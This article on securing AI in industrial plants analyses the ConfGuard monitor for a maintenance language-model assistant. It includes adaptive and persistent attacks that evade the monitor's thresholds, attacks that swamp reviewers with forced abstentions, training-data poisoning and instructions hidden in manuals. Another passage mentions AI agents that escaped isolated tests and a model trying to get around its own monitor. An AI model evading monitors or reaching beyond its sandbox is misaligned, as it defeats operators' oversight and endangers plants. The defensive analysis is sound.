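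If the condition is true, the monitor abstains, meaning it stops the process and passes the decision to a person. Suppose A is 80 cycles and τ is 20. An estimate of 70 passes, but a sudden drop to 15 goes to a maintenance planner. The actual check uses slightly different values of A for rises and falls because the estimates are capped at 125 cycles. It also rejects estimates too close to zero.

The second check runs after the language model and compares the urgency of the proposed work order with a fixed rule. On normal data, at least 90 per cent of true values should be within about 28 cycles of the estimate, so an estimate of 70 gives a range of 42 to 98. The rule requires an inspection for that range. If a false bulletin leads the model to propose immediate replacement, the check rejects the order, even if the order correctly reports 70 cycles. The model gets one more attempt before the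 decision goes to a person.

The published formula for this rule seems to contain an error. It requires immediate maintenance only if the top of the range is below 25 cycles, which would need an estimate below minus 3. But the tests produced many orders for immediate maintenance, and a later calculation in the paper uses the bottom of the range. If a plant copied the formula as printed, its monitor would almost never permit urgent repairs. Because the rule is in the trusted base, no other component would catch the mistake.

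### Results against a fixed attack

Arunkumar and colleagues ran their main tests on simulated jet-engine data with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. The attackers in the table did not know the monitor's thresholds. Each success rate comes from three runs of 100 queries.

| Defence | Text attack on urgency | Text attack on other details | Sensor attack | Text and sensor attack | Normal decisions sent to a person |
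|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule written in the prompt, no monitor | 29% | 18% | 54% | 67% | Not possible |
| Remaining-life check only | 26% | 16% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Urgency check only | 0% | 18% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

The 0 per cent success rate for text attacks on urgency is less impressive than it looks, as the paper acknowledges, because the test counts an attack as successful if the order's urgency differs from the rule, and the monitor rejects every such order. The result shows only that the monitor worked as intended.

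The urgency check on its own made sensor attacks more successful. False readings produced a false estimate, and the rule then required immediate maintenance for a healthy machine. Without the check, the language model proposed an inspection in 102 of 300 cases, which happened to be safe. With the check, the monitor rejected those proposals, and the model gave the wrong answer required by the rule on its second attempt.

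Even when nobody was attacking, the five small models broke the rule in 41 to 65 per cent of their first answers, usually by choosing an inspection. All five complied after one correction. In practice, the fixed rule sets the urgency and the model finds the procedure, parts and technician, so a plant could get much the same result by setting the urgency in ordinary code and leaving the rest of the work order to the model. Larger models might follow the rule better, but only small ones were tested.

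ConfGuard hardly protects the rest of the order, such as part numbers and technicians' qualifications. Adding a second monitor, which tracks whether a value came from retrieved text, reduced successful attacks on those details from 16 per cent to 0, but people had to review 24 per cent of the attacked orders. The paper assumes that errors in these details cost between $100 and $2,000 each, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure. A wrong part in a high-pressure or chemical system could cost far more.

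### An attacker who knows the thresholds

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the thresholds and the rule and designs false sensor readings to stay within them. A detector that flagged unusual sensor readings stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attacker got past it and triggered unnecessary maintenance in 50.4 per cent of tests on healthy machines. The same attacker succeeded in 4.6 per cent of tests against the remaining-life check. That check does better because it measures the error in cycles of remaining life, which limits how far a hidden attack can shift the estimate.

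The 4.6 per cent applies to an attacker with only one chance. An attacker who kept falsifying the readings succeeded in 63.8 per cent of cases, because each false estimate that passed became part of the history for the next check. A detector that retrains on its own readings has the same weakness. Starting from the maximum of 125 cycles, four steps could be enough. When the monitor updated its reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, the attacker's success rate fell to 48 per cent, but with inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5 per cent.

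Hiding a failing machine is the more damaging attack. When the attacker had one chance, the success rate was 15.1 per cent against a simpler check with fixed limits and 0 against the remaining-life check. The rate fell from 80.8 to 9.9 per cent on simulated engines with six operating conditions, and from 50 to 18.3 per cent on real data from a compressed-air unit on the Porto metro. A persistent attacker succeeded in 22.1 per cent of cases on the main dataset, with or without a monitor. The attacker did not succeed more often because the false readings could raise this network's estimates only a little, so a different network might be more vulnerable.

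### Forcing the monitor to abstain

When data looks suspicious, ConfGuard abstains and refers the decision to a person. An attacker who can't get a wrong work order through may still be able to make ConfGuard abstain so often that the assistant is useless. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore count forced abstention as an attack. In their test, false sensor readings designed to force abstention sent 96.1 per cent of decisions to people.

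The paper allows 30 minutes of a maintenance planner's time for each one. If a plant makes 40 such decisions a day, the normal rate of 8 per cent takes about an hour and a half of staff time, and an attack would raise that to more than 19 hours. Planners might start approving orders without reading them, like the operator in the CSIRO scenario, or ask someone to turn the monitor off. The attacker could then switch to readings that cause a wrong decision.

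Arunkumar and colleagues don't offer a tested defence, though they point out that this attack is easy to notice, because a sudden rise in abstentions across many machines is a warning. They also say a plant needs a limit on abstentions and a plan for when the monitor is overloaded. One option is to put the affected machine back on its fixed maintenance schedule and have someone inspect its sensors by hand. The plan should never let unchecked orders through to reduce the backlog.

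### Keeping the monitor out of reach

ConfGuard's results assume that the attacker can't alter the monitor, its settings, its calibration data or the network that estimates remaining life. The paper places the monitor with the historian's systems, separate from the assistant. That is a reasonable start, but a historian often has many users, and a shared administrator password would undo the separation. The table lists the main things a plant has to protect.

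| Component | Effect of tampering | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Network that estimates remaining life | A failing machine appears to wear at a normal rate | A signed file that the monitor's computer checks at every start |
| Calibration data | The permitted error becomes too large | A copy on write-once discs |
| Thresholds and urgency rule | The monitor accepts harmful orders or requires them | Approval by two people and tests with known cases |
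| Monitor software | Any order can pass | A separate computer on which the assistant has no account |
| Connection to the work-order system | The assistant avoids the monitor | A work-order system that accepts only orders the monitor has signed |

A separate computer for the monitor need not be expensive, since the checks took about a tenth of a millisecond per decision on one processor core. Like the signature-checking software, the monitor needs its own maintainer and should arrive on a different disc from the assistant.

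Calibration is harder for a small plant. To keep the expected share of false abstentions at 5 per cent, the monitor needs at least 19 histories of normal operation from comparable machines. The Porto data contained only two, and the monitor abstained in 7.5 per cent of normal cases. A waterworks with four pumps would probably have to get histories from the manufacturer or from other plants, and could then no longer assume that an attacker had no access to the calibration data.

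### The model's own conduct

ConfGuard assumes that outsiders may mislead the language model but does not consider a model that tries to get around the monitor on its own. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems, so a threat model has to state "the language model is not an attacker" as an assumption. An air gap doesn't make this assumption safe, because the assistant may be on the same side of the gap as the PLCs.

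The urgency check would still work without the assumption, since it rejects a wrong order whatever the cause. Separating the assistant from the monitor would matter more, because the assistant could try to use any account or network connection it had. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", with narrow permissions, controlled access to tools and human approval. For a maintenance assistant, this could mean read-only access to a copy of the historian, no network route to the PLCs and no right to add documents to its own retrieval corpus.

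## Government guidance on AI in control systems and on isolation

A maintenance assistant that can read plant data but has no route to the PLCs fits current government guidance on AI in control systems in general. Agencies in seven countries prefer sending plant data out to the AI system over giving it lasting access to the control network. Australia also wants operators to be able to cut every outside connection for three months, which could leave an AI system outside the plant with no data. An operator who follows both pieces of advice has to decide which models the plant can run without while it is isolated.

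### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing legal duties. It covers machine learning models, language models and AI agents, though owners may also apply it to older statistical methods.

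The agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job just as well. Their worked example is a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The fictional owner hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and lists one risk, which is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example leaves out the opposite error, in which the model reports a failing generator as healthy. An attacker who wanted to damage the generator would try to cause that error, so a threat model based on this example should add it.

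The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Nobody can approve every command in a control loop that repeats within milliseconds, so where AI updates the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to decide when a person must step in. At the invented water works, a model might be free to move the set point between 2.40 and 2.60 metres but need an operator's approval to go outside that range. If the PLC enforces the limit, a backdoored model could then raise the set point by at most 10 centimetres from its usual 2.50 metres.

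The agencies' strongest warning is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. This clearly applies to language models, but it is less clear whether it applies to small predictive models. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks that such models already perform in some controllers. The guidance doesn't definitely answer whether an owner should let a learned model shut down a pump in an emergency. The cautious reading is that a fixed rule should make that decision, and the model may only raise an alarm.

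The guidance also leaves a conflict over retraining unresolved. The agencies recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, and in the same passage they tell owners to include data poisoning in their threat models, but they don't explain how to do both. Owners could hold new readings until someone has checked the sensor by hand, although updates would then be less than continuous.

### One-way export as a threat model

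CISA and its partners prefer a design they call "push-based", in which the plant sends out the data the AI system needs and the AI system has no lasting access to the control network. For data sent to the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores where staff can check what leaves. A data diode is the strictest form of one-way transfer. A server that sends out a file every hour can also work, but its connection may carry traffic inwards if it is misconfigured.

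For the invented water works, the design amounts to this threat model:

- Asset: the PLC and the tank it controls.
- Goal: the attacker wants to send a command to the PLC.
- Access: the attacker controls the AI system on the office network.
- Knowledge: the attacker has the model and all the exported data.
- Trusted base: the one-way link, everything on the plant's side of it, and the staff who act on the model's advice.

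The design works well against this attacker, because taking over the AI system gives no route into the plant. But the trusted base is very large, and several of the attacks described earlier start inside it. For example, if someone tampers with a sensor, the link delivers its false readings and the model gives wrong advice, although nobody has broken into the model. An intruder in the office could also alter the readings after they arrive, but the model's operators can detect this if the plant signs each record before export.

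The agencies prefer operators to export only the features or summaries that a model needs. This gives a thief less to study, but it also removes detail needed to detect tampering. An hourly average discards the second-by-second noise that identifies a sensor, and reduces a two-hour replay to two values. Checks for replayed data and checks of sensor noise therefore have to run inside the plant, before anyone summarises the readings.

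A model behind a data diode also can't get a missing record resent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations by dropping handshakes, the exchanges that many programs need before they send data. If the plant numbers its records, software on the receiving side can at least detect gaps and stop the model from giving advice.

People still carry the model's advice back into the plant. Suppose an attacker makes the model wrongly report that the level sensor reads 20 centimetres too high, and a technician corrects the sensor by that amount. The PLC, which is set to stop filling at 2.50 metres, now receives a reading of 2.30 at that level and keeps filling until the true level is 2.70. The attacker can do this without sending any message across the link into the plant.

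Human approval prevents this only if the technician has evidence other than the model's output. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Here, measuring the tank by hand before changing the calibration would be enough. The threat model should list every kind of change that staff make on the AI model's advice and the independent check that comes before each one.

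### Three months without outside connections

The Australian Signals Directorate set the three-month target in 2025. Its July 2026 advice on how to achieve isolation refers to an "extended period", but iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the target still applies. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the agency, told iTnews that the advice does mean full air-gapping, probably as a last resort. She said a company might manage for a week or two without its billing system, but a three-month target forces it to plan properly. The figure is therefore a planning tool, not a forecast of how long a crisis will last. The agency can't enforce its guidance, and Australia's Home Affairs department would decide whether to make any of it compulsory.

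The July advice includes a five-stage plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between the control network and other networks. It then cuts the less important links to other operators' control systems, and finally everything else. A model on the office network normally stops receiving data from the control network at the third stage. The Australian Signals Directorate says that data diodes may let some data continue to flow during a long isolation, but tells operators to seek expert advice first. Even then, the attack might be on the office network, so staff would have little reason to trust a model running there.

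The table compares a model in the office with one on the control network during complete isolation.

| | Model outside the plant | Model inside the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Plant data stops | Local readings continue, but weather forecasts and data from other utilities stop |
| Updates | The supplier can still update the software, but has no new plant data | Updates stop unless staff carry them in |
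| Accuracy | The model can't track the plant, and may be out of date when the link reopens | Accuracy falls as the plant changes, unless staff can retrain on site |
| Licences and logins | They continue as long as the office network works | They may fail if they depend on an outside server |

Licences could cause the most abrupt failure. A model whose software has to contact its supplier every 30 days could stop a third of the way through the three months. A weekend isolation test would not reveal this. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends keeping licensed engineering software for all critical equipment on site, and the same precaution makes sense for models. Owners should ask suppliers to confirm in the contract that the software runs offline for at least 90 days. Staff can also test a copy on a disconnected spare computer with the clock set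 three months ahead.

Logins can fail in a similar way. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells login systems, says single sign-on has limits in disconnected plants and recommends registering contractors locally in advance.

A less obvious dependency is on synchronised clocks. Suppose the detector compares two level sensors whose clocks drift apart by one second a day. After 90 days, readings with the same time stamp are taken 90 seconds apart. If the water is rising by 3 centimetres a minute, the two readings differ by 4.5 centimetres, although both sensors measure the level accurately. With an alarm threshold of 5 centimetres, that leaves only half a centimetre for ordinary noise. A shared clock inside the plant prevents this, even if it runs slightly fast or slow.

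How much accuracy the model loses depends on the plant and the detector. Suppose a detector that has missed an update still expects an outflow of 15 litres a second, but by the third month customers use only 14. The tank then rises 0.6 centimetres a minute more than predicted. A threshold of 5 centimetres on each one-minute residual would not trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum test, which is better at catching slow tampering, would raise a false alarm after 15 minutes if it had an allowance of 0.25 centimetres a minute and a limit of 5 centimetres.

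A crisis may also change how a plant operates faster than the seasons do. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and suppliers' support. A waterworks forced to change its treatment chemicals may enter a state its detector wasn't trained on, at a time when the supplier can't help retrain the detector.

A plant that misses updates takes in fewer files, which gives an attacker fewer chances to deliver a tampered model. However, the computers that scan incoming drives may also miss updates.

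Hutchison distinguishes systems that keep the water flowing from those that only keep the business running, and owners can apply the same distinction to their models. If the plant can operate safely for three months without a model, the model can stay outside the isolated network and stop when the link closes. Otherwise, the model has to be inside, with its own clock, licences and logins, and with staff who can retrain it or replace it with fixed rules. Plants can probably do without most maintenance models for that long. A small anomaly detector may be worth keeping inside, since outside security companies can't monitor the plant once the link closes.

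Plants should also hold some isolation drills with every model switched off. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They recommend that any process using AI be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.

### Assuming a breach

Isolating a network does little to stop an intruder who is already inside it. Zero trust is an approach to security that starts from this possibility. It grants no user or device access based on network location alone, and checks each request by identity, context and risk. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published a zero-trust guide for operational technology, intended mainly for government organisations. They warn that people can bridge air gaps, and advise against buying equipment whose security depends on an air gap or network separation alone.

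In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a similar document for defence networks. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the document also assumes that a breach is possible or has already happened, and the NSA's announcement sets no deadline for acting on it. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also says AI in control systems creates new attack surfaces.

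A plant that trusts everything behind its air gap treats every device there as part of the trusted base. That becomes harder to defend as the number of devices grows. If each of n devices has an independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 devices each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real compromises are rarely independent, because one tampered update can reach many devices. But the calculation shows why engineers would be wrong to assume that every device is sound just because each one probably is.

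Engineers apply "assume breach" to the water works by taking one component at a time, supposing that an attacker controls it, and asking what the attacker could reach from there. If the historian has an administrator account on the PLC, for example, an attacker who breaches the historian could open the inlet valve. If the historian can only receive readings, the same breach corrupts the archive and misleads any model that uses it, but the valve keeps working. Engineers who find such an account can remove it, which also limits attackers nobody has anticipated.

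Assuming a breach creates a problem for anomaly detectors, which may already have learned an intruder's behaviour as normal. CISA and its partners call this kind of detection highly effective in OT, as long as the learning period covers every mode of operation. Their assumption of a breach suggests a second condition, that someone independently checks the training period for signs of an intruder. The guide also describes specification-based detection, in which engineers define valid behaviour. This doesn't require clean training data, but someone has to write the rules and update them when the plant changes.

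Zero trust has limits in a plant. Like message authentication, it accepts false readings from a genuine sensor with altered calibration. It also shrinks the trusted base without eliminating it, because the component that checks identities must itself be trusted. CISA and its partners accept that owners can't apply office methods wholesale to control systems, and insist on emergency access so that a failed login never prevents staff from making the process safe.

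For the same reason, they generally consider signing messages safer than encrypting them. If a certificate expires, operators can still read an unencrypted message and carry on, which is useful in a plant that may not be able to renew certificates for three months.

### Zones, conduits and AI-specific rules

Some engineers think existing standards already deal with most of this. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of international industrial security standards, divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and connects them through controlled links called conduits. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which helps write the standards, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following them "should have little risk from embedded AI". If the owner doesn't allow a device's built-in AI to communicate outside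 its zone, the zone boundary blocks the traffic.

Lee Coffey and Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation take a similar view. Blocker cites an IBM survey in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI, which she sees as a familiar security failure. The survey is weak evidence about plants, though, because the breaches happened in company networks rather than control systems, according to Food Engineering. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty partly disagrees and thinks AI requires additional measures, such as checking third-party models before use. Claroty and Rockwell both sell products in this market, so neither is neutral.

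Testing the zone rules against the kinds of attack in earlier sections gives a mixed result.

| Problem | Effect of zone rules | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI tries to contact its maker | They block the connection, unless the device has its own radio | A check for unlisted radios |
| A tampered sensor misleads a detector | None, because the readings use a permitted connection | An independent measurement |
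| A delivered model contains a backdoor | They limit what the model's computer can reach, but the wrong answers get through | Records of the model's origin and a second model to compare |
| A manual contains instructions for a language model | They limit which systems the assistant can reach | Limits on what it may do there |
| A model becomes inaccurate | None | Regular tests and a fallback without AI |

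The table doesn't test the whole 62443 series, which goes beyond zones and conduits and includes requirements for how suppliers develop their products. Some of the extra measures are also ordinary engineering, such as a second measurement of level, which was good practice long before machine learning.

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell owners to add AI to their existing risk assessments and keep using access controls, encryption and audits. They don't propose a separate system for AI. They want further measures because a model can give wrong answers even when its network is secure, and because people may be unable to explain or audit those answers. They also say that current international AI standards mostly concern office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required in plants.

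The two sides therefore disagree less than Reynolds's remark suggests. A plant with little money should begin with zones, because they limit the damage from any compromised device, with or without AI. But Reynolds's claim of "little risk" is too strong for a model whose output staff act on, and especially for one that moves a valve. The owner of such a model also has to test its data and answers, because restricting connections doesn't ensure that either is correct.

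## A worked threat model for one plant, with its assumptions

Under government guidance, owners should test a model's data and its answers, but which tests matter depends on the plant. The plant in this example is a fuller version of the water works in earlier examples. Both the plant and its figures are invented.

### The plant

The tank supplies a village. It has a floor of 10 square metres and walls 3.40 metres high. Three sensors measure the water level. A single PLC takes the middle reading and moves the inlet valve to hold the water at 2.50 metres. If the sensors report 2.49, 2.51 and 0.80, the PLC uses 2.49, so one false sensor can't move the water far, whatever it reports.

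Every minute, the supervisory server collects the three readings for the operators' screens and the historian. An anomaly detector predicts each sensor's reading from the other two and raises an alarm if any reading differs from its prediction by more than 5 centimetres. An engineer retrains the detector on site each month, using the past month's readings that raised no alarm. Commands from the server reach the PLC through a reference monitor, a separate checker like the one proposed for maintenance assistants. The monitor accepts a new set point only if it is between 2.40 and 2.60 metres.

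No cable or radio link leaves the site. Updates arrive by USB drive, and one contract technician services all three sensors.

The owner wants to show that an attacker who controls one sensor or the supervisory server can't empty or overflow the tank, and that an attacker who controls two sensors can't do so without triggering an alarm.

### Harms and assets

The engineers start with physical harm. If the inlet closes while 15 litres a second flow out, the level falls by 9 centimetres a minute and the tank is empty in about 28 minutes. The village loses water pressure, and dirty water may seep into the pipes. If 20 litres a second flow in with the same outflow, the level rises by 3 centimetres a minute and the tank overflows after 30 minutes. Staff who check the tank once an hour could miss either event. Repeated false alarms do harm more slowly, by leading staff to switch the detector off.

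The assets are the things that must be right to prevent these harms: the water level, the operators' knowledge of it, the PLC's program, the sensors' calibration, the detector's weights and threshold, and the archive used to train the detector.

A published checklist helps the engineers find assets they have forgotten. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a working machine learning system, from the data store to the program that monitors the model's performance. The list is based on the platforms of Uber and Google, so some of it, such as trying out a new model on a small share of live data, does not apply to a village water works. But it includes the data that engineers use to decide whether a new model is good enough. An attacker who could alter that data could get a bad detector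 approved, so the engineers add the data to their assets.

### Data flows

The next step is to trace where a false value could go. Software engineers do this with taint analysis, which marks a suspect value and everything it influences. *Cyber-Physical Taint Analysis in Multi-stage Manufacturing Systems (MMS)* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method from computer programs to machinery. Under its rules, a distorted control signal taints a motor's motion, the motion taints the product, and a defect in the product taints the signals that measure it.

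The same tracing works on paper for the tank. Suppose someone makes sensors 1 and 2 read too low:

1. The PLC's middle reading is too low, so the PLC opens the inlet valve.
2. The water rises, and sensor 3 correctly reports a level that the attacker has chosen.
3. The server copies all three readings to the screens, the historian and the detector.
4. At the end of the month, any readings that raised no alarm go into the next detector's training data.

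The second step would be missing from a network diagram, because the connection between sensors 1 and 3 is the water itself.

Engineers can also trace backwards from an overflow. The PLC controls the inlet valve and depends on its sensors, set point and program. The program came from an engineer's laptop, and its last update came on the USB drive. Engineers also use the drive to send historian data to the detector's supplier when they need help, so the supplier holds a record of the plant's behaviour.

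### Attackers, access and knowledge

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor technician | All three sensors | Their calibration and the make of detector |
| Someone at the detector's supplier | Files on the USB drive, but nothing in the plant | The detector as delivered, and exported data |
| Intruder on the village's office network | The computer where staff prepare the USB drive | Public manuals and any plant files on that network |
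| Dishonest plant engineer | The PLC's program, the historian and retraining | Everything, including the threshold |

Attackers can also work together. A technician who buys a stolen copy of the detector has the first attacker's access and the second's knowledge.

A small plant can't assume that nobody would attack it. TechRadar's *Des hackers utilisent des malwares générés par IA pour frapper les infrastructures* reports that a July 2026 attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota showed signs of Iranian involvement.

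The owner leaves the dishonest engineer out of this threat model because hardly any of its conclusions would hold if an attacker could rewrite the PLC's program. This is a large omission, since Liu, Yang and colleagues cite two surveys in which insider attacks were among the top security challenges for air-gapped control systems. The owner should put the exclusion in writing and require a second person to approve every change to the PLC, which would at least prevent one engineer from acting alone.

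The trusted base therefore consists of the PLC and its program, the link from the PLC to the server, the first installation of the detector, the monthly training data, the reference monitor, and at least two of the three sensors.

### Listing attacks with two catalogues

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains two lists that help engineers think of attacks. One, ATT&CK for ICS, covers industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the list's October 2026 version has 78 techniques under 12 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. Two tactics are specific to industry: "Inhibit Response Function", which includes silencing alarms, and "Impair Process Control".

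The other list, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems and is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security company, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025.

The engineers match each technique in both lists to a part of the plant or write down why it can't apply. The air gap rules out several ways in, such as internet-exposed devices and remote-access services, but leaves removable media, visitors' laptops and tampered supplies. The table shows five of the resulting attacks.

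| Attack on the plant | Closest match in ATT&CK for ICS | Closest match in ATLAS | What the engineers have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician changes a sensor's calibration | Unauthorized reporting message | Evasion | The same false reading also moves the valve |
| False readings enter the monthly retraining | None | Poisoned training data | The attacker never has to touch the archive |
| The USB drive carries a backdoored detector | Supply chain compromise | Tampered model | Who carries the drive and who checks it |
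| An infected laptop changes the PLC's program | Transient cyber asset, modify program | None | The detector may learn from the results |
| A thief copies the detector at the supplier | Theft of operational information | Proxy model built from stolen files | The plant's own logs show nothing |

ATT&CK for ICS describes attacks on control equipment and the computers around it. Before MITRE's October 2026 update, the list had no technique for corrupting training data or a model file, or for adjusting a sensor by hand. The update added AI-focused techniques, but to the separate catalogue for office networks.

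ATLAS has the opposite weakness. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) shows that 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics at the time came from the office catalogue. It has no equivalent of "Impair Process Control", so an engineer using only ATLAS could stop at "the model gives a wrong answer" without considering the effect on the valve. Recent work has also concentrated on other systems. For example, MITRE (2026) reports that its first attack rehearsal scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

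Some ATLAS techniques need adapting for an isolated plant. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information that keeps a copy of ATLAS, describes one technique in which an attacker copies a private model by querying it repeatedly and training an imitation on the answers. An outsider can't query this plant's detector, so the engineers should cross out that technique. They should keep the related one, in which the attacker trains an imitation from files already gathered.

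ATLAS also grades the evidence for its techniques. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, as the published evasion and poisoning attacks on water-treatment detectors have. The grades are useful in a plant's threat model because they separate attacks that someone has carried out from those that researchers have only shown to be possible.

The engineers should note which version of each list they used, because MITRE changes the names and grouping of techniques. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) added sub-techniques to the industrial list.

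### Joining the attacks in a graph

A list doesn't show which attacks make others possible. An attack graph does, by connecting each step to the conditions it needs. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an existing tool for drawing such graphs, to cover machine learning. An AND node in the graph needs all its conditions, and an OR node needs only one. For an overflow without an alarm, the water works' graph begins like this:

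- Overflow without an alarm = the PLC reads too low AND the detector stays silent.
- The PLC reads too low = two sensors read too low OR someone has changed the PLC's program.
- The detector stays silent = all three sensors agree on a false level OR the detector has learned to accept the difference OR someone has replaced its model file.

The graph shows that a technician with access to all three sensors needs nothing else. It also helps the owner compare repairs, since a useful repair blocks several paths at once.

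Bitton and colleagues score the risk of each attack path by multiplying together the likelihoods of its steps and its impact. In their worked example, an attacker on the internet can either fool a model by querying it or break into two servers and poison its training data. The querying path scores 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.2. The poisoning path scores 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.1, so they advise fixing the querying path first.

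That order depends on a doubtful number. The published formula gives poisoning attacks a likelihood of 0.71 for low performance and 0.35 for high performance, but the worked example uses 0.35 for low performance. With 0.71, the second path also scores 0.2. The example may well be right and the formula a misprint, but a plant shouldn't set its priorities by such a small difference in scores.

The method also undervalues poisoning at the invented water works. Eight experts, whose answers agreed fairly well, ranked the attacker's requirements for the scoring system. They considered control of sensor data easy to obtain and access to training data difficult. Poisoning requires write access to the training data, so it received a low severity score. But at this plant, anyone who controls a sensor has that access, because the sensor's readings are added every minute to next month's training data.

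Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong result when two steps depend on the same person. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the technician is dishonest, and that a dishonest technician would certainly alter two sensors and have an even chance of poisoning the detector. The chance that both attacks succeed is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. A program that multiplies the two branches' separate probabilities counts the technician's dishonesty twice and gets 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.005 per cent, which is a hundred times too low. The graph is therefore more reliable for finding paths than for ranking them.

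### Two opposite trusted bases

Published studies differ on which parts of a plant to trust. Liu, Yang and colleagues' threat model for manufacturing allows for malware or an insider having changed the PLC's program, and for the supervisory computer and network being compromised too. They trust the sensors, motor drives, and remote input and output units. The poisoning studies use the malicious-sensor model, which is almost the reverse because only the sensors are suspect.

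Liu, Yang and colleagues want to find out whether a defect came from an attack or a worn part, and which component caused it, so they need some measurement they can trust. In their single-motor test setup, a separate device collected the physical measurements. Trusting those measurements is therefore more reasonable than if they had come through the suspect PLC.

Their trust in sensors fits less well with their concern about insiders, because someone with permission to edit a PLC's program can often physically reach the sensors too. A hot rolling mill, their example of a full-size plant, often has 10 to 30 rolling stations, so guarding every sensor there would be much harder than in a laboratory.

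The owner of the water works can't combine the two kinds of result to cover both attackers. A tracing method that works when the PLC is compromised depends on true sensor readings, while a detector that withstands tampered sensors depends on an uncompromised PLC. A technician who connects an infected laptop to the PLC while servicing the sensors would defeat both methods.

### The assumptions and their checks

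The table lists what the owner's two conclusions depend on. Each assumption has a check that staff can carry out without outside help.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Conclusion that fails if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sensors: at least two report the true level | Calibration records signed by someone other than the technician | The PLC holds the water near 2.50 metres | An operator measures the tank by hand |
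| Protected controller link: nobody alters messages between the PLC and the server | A short cable in one locked room | Operators and the detector see the readings that the PLC uses | Compare the PLC's own display with the screen at irregular times |
| Sound PLC program | A signed copy of the approved program, and a key switch that blocks changes | One false sensor can't move the water far | Read the program back with a laptop that has never joined the plant's network |
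| Clean first installation | A valid supplier signature, checked with a key that arrived separately | A difference from the first detector reveals tampering | Compare its answers with those of a detector from another supplier |
| Honest retraining data | Hand measurements from the same month | The detector raises an alarm when two sensors drift away from the third | Run the first detector beside each new one |
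| Untouched monitor | A different maintainer, and no account for the server's users | An intruder on the server can't overflow the tank | Lock the inlet valve shut, send a set point of 3.50 metres and confirm that the monitor refuses it |
| Independent sensors | Different people service them, and they come from different manufacturers | Tampering with two sensors is very unlikely | For each pair, list every person, tool and supplier that can reach both |

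Some of the checks are weaker than they look. A monthly hand measurement can show that the month's training data drifted, but it can't stop an overflow that takes half an hour. Comparing displays fails if malware in the PLC has falsified both displays. Comparing readings with one another also wouldn't expose an attacker on the controller link, who can inject false readings that are consistent with each other.

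Removing an assumption is better than having staff keep checking it. A mechanical float that shuts the inlet at 3.20 metres needs no PLC, network or detector. Preventing an overflow would then not depend on any assumption in the table, as long as the technician doesn't also service the float. The float wouldn't stop the tank from running dry, so the owner would still need the table for that harm.

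### Three sensors and one technician

Suppose that each sensor has a probability p of 1 per cent of being false because of tampering, and that tampering with one makes tampering with the others no more likely. The probability that two or more are false is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03 per cent.

The PLC ignores a single false sensor, but this protects the water works less than it appears to, because the same technician services all three sensors. If the 1 per cent is the chance that this technician is dishonest, and a dishonest technician would alter all three, the probability of two or more false sensors is also 1 per cent, about 34 times as high as if the sensors were independent.

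Most plants lie between these extremes. The next table assumes that part of each sensor's 1 per cent comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a technician, a calibration tool or a supplier. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation for equipment faults.

| Share of the risk from a common cause | Probability that two or more sensors are false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 per cent |
| One tenth | 0.12 per cent |
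| Half | 0.51 per cent |
| All | 1 per cent |

Even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, the common cause accounts for about four-fifths of the total, so buying better sensors would help less than changing who services them.

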